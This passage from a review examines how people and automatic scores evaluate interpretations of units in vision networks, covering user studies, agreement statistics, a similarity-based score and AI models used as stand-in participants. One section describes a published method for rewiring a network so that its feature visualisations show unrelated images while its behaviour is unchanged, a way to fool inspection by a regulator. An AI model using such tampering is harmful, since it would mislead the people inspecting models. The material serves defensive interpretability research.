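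The team had also expected experts to do better than lay people. The evidence against this expectation is weaker, because the groups were too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

Participants gave some correct answers that the researchers could not explain, which suggests that outside readers can sometimes see a pattern the researchers miss. But a participant who guesses is right half the time, and a correct choice doesn't reveal what the person saw. If Borowski and colleagues had asked participants to describe the pattern for each of those units, they could have looked for new photographs that fitted the description and measured whether these activated the unit.

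Zimmermann and colleagues report that reviewers and audience members who had commented on the earlier paper gave them the idea for their next experiment, the 2021 occlusion study. It found that synthetic images helped no more than photographs, a result they describe as "contrary to wide-spread community intuition". In both cases, many specialists had looked at the same kind of picture and agreed that it was informative, but nobody had measured how informative it was compared with a simple alternative.

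### Experts who could not see a pattern

Cases in which computer vision experts rejected the authors' reading of a particular picture are harder to find. The doctoral students who misread most HOG glyphs come close, but they were naming the object in a photograph, not interpreting a unit. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) studied practitioners who had to describe features of a network.

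Their tool, Barlow, helps engineers identify which visual features are associated with a classifier's mistakes. It takes these features from a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image, because such networks' features are easier to visualise. For each feature, it shows the photographs that activate it most, heatmaps of the active regions, and copies of the photographs altered to strengthen the feature.

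The researchers' own examples show how easily an interpretation can change. The photographs for one feature all contained sky, water and ground, and only the heatmaps suggested that it responded to the ground. For another feature, the heatmaps highlighted a monkey's body in one photograph, its tail in another and its face in a third. The altered copies exaggerated the limbs and tail, so the researchers settled on limbs and tail as their interpretation. Someone who had stopped at the photographs or the heatmaps could reasonably have chosen a different label.

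Singla and colleagues recruited 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft who had worked on vision tasks. In a one-hour session, each examined two groups of images, with a small decision tree showing which features were linked to errors. The first group was one of five whose most important features crowd workers had found easy to describe. The researchers chose the second group at random.

All 14 practitioners could describe the features of at least one group, and 10 could describe those of both. The other four had trouble with features that seemed to combine two or more concepts, such as sky and wires, and with features where they could not work out how the look of an image related to the strength of the activation. They wanted to see more examples before settling on a description.

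If all four failures involved the randomly chosen group, the success rate for that group was 10 out of 14, or 71%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 88%. Practitioners can therefore describe many such features but not all of them. The result is weaker evidence that their descriptions were right, because the researchers did not score them against new images. One participant thought that a feature "looks like a hair detector" and should play no part in recognising seat belts. That may be correct, but authors interpret their own pictures with the same kind of confidence.

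The researchers also collected crowd workers' opinions on 1,200 visualisations, nearly all rated by five people each. More than 800 averaged above 3 for both ease of understanding and confidence. For fewer than 1% of the visualisations, most workers found none of the three views useful. These figures also measure whether people could form an interpretation, not whether it was correct.

In other studies, specialists and outsiders agreed. *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023) showed visualisations of six groups of images to 11 computer experts and 13 people from other fields, in Brazil and France. Participants said which part of a dog or cat the lighter regions corresponded to, and the two groups agreed about the concepts. The question helped them agree because it told them that the answer was an animal part, which left no natural way to say that the network was responding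 to something else, such as the carpet.

The evidence that experts overturn authors' interpretations is mostly indirect, because none of these studies had experts interpret a single unit without seeing its published label and then showed by measurement that their interpretation was better than the label. The studies show instead that experts sometimes fail to see a pattern, or do no better with a well-known kind of picture than with a plain photograph.

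### Branches and water

In a September 2026 study, Chiaburu and colleagues more directly tested two features from a sparse autoencoder trained on photographs of birds. The researchers had already decided that one feature responded to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water, but they did not tell participants.

For each feature, participants saw five photographs that strongly activated it, each divided into 16 squares with the activation printed on every square as 0, 1 or 2. They wrote down what they thought the feature responded to, then predicted the activation of every square in ten new photographs, five that activated the feature strongly and five chosen at random. The survey took 25 minutes on average.

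The researchers report that most participants identified "branches" and "water", but give no exact count. They based this statement on only 16 of the 21 people who took part, after removing five whose explanations of both features were missing or very unspecific, such as "I don't know" or "an object part". Such answers may be bad data in an opinion survey, but in a blind reading they are failures to recover the label. If "most" means at least 9 of the 16, the success rate among all 21 participants is between 43% and 76%.

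Some of the remaining answers were also ambiguous. One participant linked the first feature to branches and the area around the bird's body, and thought it might relate to the animal's habitat or size. Another wrote "background/tree" and "background/water". An author may accept matches that a stricter judge may reject, and the paper mentions no independent judges or decoy labels.

Predicting activations was harder than naming. The researchers calculated the correlation between each participant's predictions and the true activations, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The average was 0.51 for branches (standard deviation 0.15) and 0.63 for water (standard deviation 0.31). The large spread for water means some people predicted its activations very well and others poorly. A correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in activation.

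These modest scores don't show that the labels were wrong. The language model Gemma did the same two tasks using written captions of the squares and scored 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water. Its explanations also named branches and water, so these interpretations evidently contain enough information to predict well. People probably lost accuracy because they had to fill in 160 numbers per feature and judge small differences in strength. One participant wrote that they could not tell a 1 from a 2.

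More specific interpretations may lead to better predictions. In six of the 20 test photographs, the feature was inactive everywhere, and 7 of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these cases. According to the researchers, these seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. But the researchers compared the descriptions themselves, apparently already knowing the scores, which a blind procedure should prevent.

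The study supports the researchers' interpretation of these two features, and it went further than most because participants were asked to use their interpretations. It can't show how outsiders would read the other features, because the researchers picked two of the most active features out of the autoencoder's 12,288. Branches and water are also familiar things with common names, and participants saw exactly where each feature was active. The paper does not state whether any participants were experts.

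### Why a reading can fail

If readers don't recover the authors' label, the authors may be wrong, but there are at least four other possible reasons, each of which requires a different control.

| Possible reason | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The interpretation is wrong | Measure activations on new images for which the authors' and readers' descriptions predict different responses | The readers' description predicts better |
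| The picture is poor | Show a different kind of picture of the same unit | Readers now recover a description that predicts activations |
| The task is unsuitable | Give trained readers a unit with a known meaning | They fail in this task but succeed in another |
| The readers lack training | Train them on other units, or add a group of experts | Trained readers or experts do clearly better |
| The unit has no simple meaning | Test many short descriptions across the full range of activations | None of them predicts well |

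Readers should first be tested on a unit whose meaning is already known. A researcher can create one by planting a simple signal, such as a coloured square, in the training photographs and confirming that a unit responds to it. If readers can't identify even this unit, their failure on the others shows little about the authors' interpretation. If they still fail after they have been trained, the problem is probably the task. Naming and predicting tasks can also give different results for the same feature, as they did for branches and water. A forced choice can be too easy, because Colin and colleagues showed that people can choose the right photograph by elimination, so success doesn't prove that they interpreted the unit correctly.

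A tool that displays a feature badly can make it look meaningless even when its meaning is simple. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that features in the early layers of vision transformers seemed impossible to interpret at first. They became readable when the researchers displayed the small patch of the image that activated each feature most. One feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only when a corner lined up with the grid the network divides images into. A reader who saw only whole photographs would have had little chance of noticing this.

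A better image can also overturn an interpretation that seemed clear. The GoogLeNet unit first looked like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads, but when the researchers generated more varied images, it turned out to respond mostly to fur. The first image was incomplete and the first interpretation was wrong, so two of the reasons in the table applied.

Showing that a unit has no simple meaning is harder, because someone may still find the right words for it. In the middle layers of vision transformers, the same study found features for things that people seldom name, such as the narrow space between two objects or the point where parallel lines seem to meet. Recognising these took considerable effort, and a reader who gave up after a minute might have concluded that they had no meaning. The "sky and wires" feature in the study by Singla and colleagues differs because it looks like a mixture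 of two features that each have an obvious name.

To find out whether the interpretation is wrong, researchers need measured activations from more than the top few images. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper way to have people judge whether a description fits images from the full range of activations. A typical unit responds weakly to nearly everything, so researchers would learn little from most images in a random sample. The team therefore shows raters the most informative images more often and corrects for this in the calculation, a technique called importance sampling. This cut the cost about thirtyfold compared with sampling images uniformly. For the dog unit, this approach would show that many photographs fitting "dog" don't activate it.

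### When readers agree with one another

Researchers often take agreement between readers as a sign that a picture has a clear meaning. But people also agree by accident, especially when they have only two answers to choose from. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of trials on which two people gave the same answer, and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each person gave each answer. A negative value means the two people systematically disagree.

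The agreement scores of at most 0.40 in the occlusion study by Zimmermann and colleagues are kappa values. If two people each choose the left and right images equally often, they will agree by chance on half of the trials. A kappa of 0.40 then corresponds to agreement on 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 70% of trials. The researchers concluded that participants shared some systematic way of deciding but also relied much on their own judgement.

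Agreement between participants need not come from understanding the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues also compared participants' choices with rules of thumb that ignore the unit, and the choices agreed most with the rule based on where people tend to look. If a dog in an image draws two participants' attention and both choose on that basis, they will agree whether or not the unit responds to dogs. The researchers also offer a more favourable explanation, that the network may have learned to use the same parts of an image that attract people's attention. Choosing by what draws the eye would then often give the right answer.

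On one unit in that study, participants scored clearly below 50%. Guessing would have given a score near 50%, so many of them must have shared a mistaken idea of what the unit responded to, and more agreement among them would have meant more wrong answers.

Kappa requires a fixed set of answers. For free descriptions, Colin and colleagues interpret agreement, plausibility and confidence scores together. Low agreement and low confidence suggest that a feature is ambiguous. High confidence in a description that fits poorly suggests a misinterpretation, which several people can share. Across the models in their study, agreement and fit tended to rise together (r = 0.80), but with only six models the correlation was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

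Disagreement doesn't prove a reading false. If 19 readers write "dog's face" and one writes "eye", "dog's face" will score higher on any measure of agreement. To test the "eye" reading, the researchers would still have to cover the eyes in a few photographs of dogs and check whether the activation drops.

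## What human reading can and cannot establish about a model

Researchers can test the interpretation that a unit responds to eyes by covering the eyes in a photograph and measuring the unit's response. People who only look at a visualisation can't run this test, and even a clear visualisation can misdescribe the model. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks whose feature visualisations are unrelated to how the networks process photographs.

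### A feather detector that looks like a doughnut

The researchers took a unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet, F, that responds to feathers. They wanted to replace it with a unit, A, that would still respond to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation would show a doughnut. For this they used another existing unit, D, which responds to doughnuts, and trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the visualisation procedure. The two are easy to tell apart, because the procedure starts from random noise and never produces anything like a photograph. The wiring amounts to:

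B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. A program that adjusts an image to raise A will therefore draw a doughnut, although doughnuts in photographs don't affect A.

By repeating this for every unit in the last layer, the researchers could shuffle all the visualisations or make them show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E occasionally misclassified a photograph as synthetic.

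A second method needed no classifier. The researchers added detectors to a layer of another network, ResNet-50, and set their thresholds too high for photographs to reach. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the detectors stayed inactive on photographs but determined the result during visualisation. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

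Someone has to tamper with a network to produce these effects, and Geirhos and colleagues say that this may rarely be a plausible threat. It would matter if a regulator used feature visualisation to inspect a company's model, since the company could alter the model first. The experiments also show why a visualisation can mislead even when the procedure works correctly. The doughnut is what activates A most strongly, and it misleads people only when they take it to show how A responds to photographs.

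### What happens in an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether photographs and synthetic images are also processed by different units in an ordinary GoogLeNet. They again used last-layer units, because each represents a known class. If the visualisation for "Labrador" shows how the network recognises Labradors, it should activate many of the same units throughout the network as photographs of Labradors do.

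At each layer, they calculated the rank correlation r between the activations for two images and converted it to a scale:

similarity = (r for visualisation and photograph − r for different classes) / (r for same class − r for different classes)

A value of 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than an unrelated photograph would. The values were close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, then rose in the last third.

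The researchers conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". Their result supports a narrower claim, partly because they tested only last-layer units in one network, with the 2017 method. Photographs of Labradors also share lawns, collars and lighting, which a visualisation that isolates the cause of a response should leave out. Leaving them out makes it less similar to the photographs. The researchers accept that early layers may differ, but they expected more similarity in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study also predicted activations better than chance from such images, so the images must contain some information about how units respond to photographs.

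The researchers recommend this check for new visualisation methods but warn that passing it doesn't make a method trustworthy. For example, VITAL, the 2025 method from Görgün and colleagues, adjusts each image until the network's activations resemble those for real photographs. It should therefore do well on the check almost by design, whether or not people draw the right conclusions from its images.

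### What the strongest response leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues express the underlying difficulty as a theorem, and a better optimiser would not remove it. They treat a unit as a function f that assigns an activation to every possible image. The reader receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, and may use any method to predict f(x) for a new image x.

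Someone who always guesses halfway between the two values will never be wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any unit, there is another with the same two images and values but such a different activation on some new image that the reader must be badly wrong about at least one of the two units.

An image with only two pixels shows why. Suppose each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and compare two units:

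f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Two units, f and g, both give their highest activation, 1, when both pixels of a two-pixel image are white, and their lowest, 0, when both are black. Their visualisations are therefore identical. But when the first pixel is white and the second is black, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. The visualisations show that both pixels matter but not how much each one matters.

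The table shows what a reader would have to know about a unit in advance for the two images to be enough.

| What the reader already knows | Can they reliably predict a new activation? | Can they reliably tell whether it is nearer the highest or the lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that the unit belongs to a trained neural network | No | No |
| The activation never falls when a pixel gets brighter | No | No |
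| The activation changes by at most a known amount between similar images | No | Only if that amount is small |
| The activation is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | No | No |
| The activation is a straight-line function of a single number | Yes | Yes |
| The activation is always the same | Yes | Yes |

These answers concern guarantees, so a single badly predicted image is enough for a "no", even if it looks like random noise that no camera would produce. The theorem also doesn't account for what people know about photographs, for example that eyes usually come with faces. People may therefore still succeed on typical photographs, though the visualisation can't guarantee it. Researchers still have to test people to find out how often they succeed.

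Natural exemplars have a similar weakness, because nine photographs also show only the top of a unit's activation range. Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining synthetic images with photographs, but they cite a 2024 study by Nanfack and others in which exemplars could be manipulated too. They advise using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it.

### Which tests would notice

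Suppose a research team mistakenly gives participants the doughnut picture for the feather unit. Participants will rate the picture as clear and, when asked what it shows, will all write "doughnut". Neither result depends on what the unit does, so neither can reveal the mistake. The same is true of preference votes, and it holds for experts as well as lay participants.

In the two-image task, participants would see doughnuts as references and choose between a photograph of feathers and one that hardly activates the unit. They would score about 50%, and the team would know that something was wrong but not what, because an unreadable picture would produce the same score. Showing photographs that activate the unit would reveal the problem in this case, since they would all contain feathers.

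A prediction task on photographs still misses two kinds of unfaithful explanation. The first names something that usually accompanies the true cause, as when people take an eye detector for a face detector. The second is right about every photograph in the test but wrong about other images. If a unit responds to dogs and also to a small yellow sticker, and no test photograph contains the sticker, participants can score 100% without anyone learning about the sticker. A high score supports a claim only about the kind of images tested, and researchers have to choose unusual images deliberately to extend that claim.

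### When computed scores and people disagree

Every such test needs participants, and a large network has far more units than anyone could test, so researchers have looked for scores a computer can calculate without them. In an early comparison, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) found that one such score did not reproduce the ranking obtained with people.

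The researchers tested three saliency methods on photographs of angry and happy faces. For each method, they kept only the pixels it marked as most important, from 5% of the image up to 60%, and hid the rest. They asked 62 crowd workers to name the emotion, with "I don't know" as a third option. They also gave the same partly hidden images to the classifier and measured how often it was right.

In Biessmann and Refiano's study, people did best with guided backpropagation, worse with layer-wise relevance propagation and worst with the plain gradient. The classifier's accuracy didn't rank the methods clearly, and the plain gradient came first for some amounts of visible pixels. Biessmann and Refiano concluded that scores computed without people don't represent how useful an explanation is to people. Kim and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between automatic metrics and human results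 in their HIVE studies.

A poor classifier may be a simpler explanation for the disagreement in the 2019 study. It classified about 59% of the complete photographs correctly, while a program that always answered "happy" would have reached 61%, because 69 of the 114 photographs showed happy faces. Its accuracy on partly hidden photographs was therefore unlikely to produce a stable ranking. The two tests also measured different things. People had to recognise the emotion in the photograph, so their score showed whether the visible pixels formed a recognisable expression, not whether the classifier had used them.

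The participants' errors are also hard to interpret. With guided backpropagation, people tended to give the same wrong answer as the classifier more often, which the researchers describe as a harmful bias towards the algorithm. But people also chose "I don't know" less often with this method, so they answered more questions and had more chances to make the same mistakes as the classifier.

### Predicting people's scores from image similarity

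A computed score is more likely to replace human participants if it imitates their task. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues published their 130,000 human responses partly so that others could develop such a score. They tested two simple predictors themselves, how rarely a unit was active and how sharply its activity stood out within an image, but neither had a meaningful relationship with people's scores.

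Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, succeeded by having a program do the two-image task. The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of images as people do. It calculates the average similarity s of a query image q to the strongly activating references R⁺ and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating references R⁻:

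Δ(q) = s(q, R⁺) − s(q, R⁻)

It does this for the correct query image q⁺ and the wrong one q⁻, and converts the difference into the probability of a correct choice:

p = σ(α(Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how sharply the probability changes with the difference. The researchers fitted α only to human scores for 5% of the units. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 trials.

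For the dog unit, a new photograph of a dog might have a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.2 to the weak ones, so Δ is 0.4. A landscape might have similarities of 0.2 and 0.5, so Δ is −0.3. Δ is 0.7 higher for the dog photograph, which makes it the better match for the unit.

The score matched human results closely. Across the 14 experimental conditions of the 2023 study, its network averages correlated with people's averages at 0.98. For single units the correlation was 0.80. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable correlation was about 0.82, because each unit's human score came from only about 30 people and was therefore imprecise. Two older similarity measures predicted the network averages just as well but reached only about 0.5 and 0.7 on the stricter test of predicting single units.

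The researchers also made predictions before collecting data. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then ran the task with 236 crowd workers. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units. The correlation for the new units was 0.85. This is strong evidence that the score predicts how crowd workers do on this task.

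### What the similarity score misses

The score also reproduces the weaknesses of the task. In the example, if the dog photograph resembled both sets of references equally, its Δ would be 0, and the program would still choose it because the landscape's Δ is −0.3. Colin and colleagues found people using the same process of elimination.

Elimination matters when researchers use the score to compare networks. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 models, and they estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. GoogLeNet scored highest, and models with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). But all 835 models averaged between about 0.80 and 0.91. Colin and colleagues found a gap of 6.4 points between the two networks they tested, so differences in how much elimination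 helps could account for a good part of this narrow range.

The program also compares only how images look. Its score doesn't show whether a person would describe the unit as an eye detector or a face detector, and nobody has checked whether it predicts results in the occlusion task. A network scored above chance even before training, when its units seemed to respond largely to colour. Images that share a colour are easy to match, but matching them doesn't show anything the network has learned. The 2024 paper also applies the score to sparse autoencoder features, but doesn't test those features on people.

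Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that if developers start training networks to score highly on the measure, a network could do so while people still couldn't follow how it reaches its decisions.

Other computed measures don't agree well enough to serve as a check, so a researcher's conclusion can depend on which one they choose. Chiaburu and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features with the original activations at four layers of DINOv2. The original activations scored better at every layer on a measure of how similar a feature's strongly activating images are. The autoencoder features scored better at three layers, and almost tied at the other, on a test of whether a language model can predict activations from a written explanation.

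### AI models as participants

Since at least 2024, researchers have also used general-purpose AI models as stand-ins for participants, deliberately collecting the kind of chatbot answers that would contaminate an ordinary user study. *ConSim (2025)* uses language models to test explanations built from concepts. It presents this as a cheap approximation that can justify a later study with people but not replace it.

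Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, made the broadest comparison. They adapted five earlier user studies and gave the tasks to 14 models that accept both text and images. They compared only the order in which people and models ranked the explanations, because a model can answer too optimistically and still get the order right. Suppose μ₁ and μ₂ are people's average scores with two explanations, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the model's errors in estimating them. The order is safe if

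|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

In the online repeat of Borowski and colleagues' experiment, people scored 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images. A model that scored 95% and 80% would overestimate human accuracy by 11 and 15 points. It would still rank photographs higher, because those errors differ by only four points and the human scores differ by 19. In the occlusion study, the conditions with reference images were about a point apart, so the same errors could easily have reversed their order.

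The rank correlation averaged 0.65 across the 14 models and five studies, with individual models ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. These figures are less precise than they look. Three of the studies compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three items has a one in two chance of a positive correlation and a one in six chance of a perfect one. In a fourth study, on advice to rejected loan applicants, the researchers checked only whether the models were less willing to follow advice that demanded bigger changes. They did not compare the models' ratings with people's ratings of the same advice.

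The weakest result among the other four studies, 0.57, came from the one with professionals. In the original study, 70 healthcare workers used explanations to improve a model's training data. Six AI models reproduced the order of the three explanation types exactly, six got it partly right and two got it mostly wrong. The participants' expertise may not be the reason for the weak result, since the differences between the human averages were also small. None of the five studies used pictures of units in a vision network, so the 0.65 can't be assumed to hold for such pictures.

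*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* reports a blinded test of synthetic images for 100 sparse autoencoder features. Four people and two AI models described each set of images and rated its clarity from 1 to 4, without knowing which of three methods had produced it. EnergyDPS ranked first in both the human and the AI ratings. This suggests that AI raters can judge clarity much as people do, but both would also give a high rating to a clear image that misrepresented the feature.

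The other is the study of branches and water by Chiaburu and colleagues, which scored predictions against real activations. Across 14 photographs, the accuracy of Gemma, which worked from captions, correlated with the participants' accuracy at 0.62 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87). When the researchers shuffled the captions in a separate test, Gemma's accuracy fell to about zero, so it was using the captions' content. But the interval runs from a very weak correlation to a strong one, and the photographs illustrated only two features.

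Gemma also predicted both features better than the average participant. This is a drawback in a stand-in for people, because a feature that a language model can work out from 80 captions may be too hard for a person. Automatic scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them (2026)* identifies structural shortcuts in public evaluation data that can inflate these scores.

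### Why experts are harder to replace

Zimmermann and colleagues used crowd workers' answers both to set α in their similarity score and to show that the score works, so it predicts what a typical crowd worker would do. That may be good enough for the two-image task, where the small study by Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. But a program that only measures resemblance can't use technical knowledge, such as which patterns are by-products of the optimisation.

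There is also little expert data to fit a better score to. The two experiments by Borowski and colleagues produced roughly 3,000 answers from 20 expert participants, compared with more than 130,000 from crowd workers in the 2023 study. If researchers pooled the two sets, the experts would contribute about 2% of the answers and have almost no influence on the resulting score.

Asking an AI model to play an expert doesn't solve the problem. In one of their five studies, Kenny and colleagues told the models to pretend to have some technical knowledge of machine learning, but compared them with non-experts. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies (2026)* shows that describing a person to a model may achieve little. The researchers gave AI models the profiles of real participants and asked them to rate how stimulating short videos were. Agreement between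 a person and their simulated counterpart was about 0.14, and rose to 0.19 for one model and 0.23 for another when the prompt included examples. Even then, this was below the 0.29 agreement between different people.

An AI model may also have been trained on the paper it is supposed to judge. Many of the best-known GoogLeNet visualisations have been online with their captions since 2017 or 2018, so a model trained on web pages may repeat "dog's head" from its training data, which would not be a blind reading. Kenny and colleagues faced a similar problem with a well-known formula for blood alcohol and replaced it with invented data. Researchers studying vision models could use units from a newly trained network, whose visualisations nobody has published.

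Some expert studies remain necessary because a ranking based on a stand-in is safe only if the stand-in's errors are small enough. To check this, researchers need the experts' own average scores, at least for a sample of units. They can use a computed score to help choose that sample. If experts could read units that are very hard according to the similarity score, and crowd workers could not, this would be direct evidence that experts have a skill that the score does not measure.
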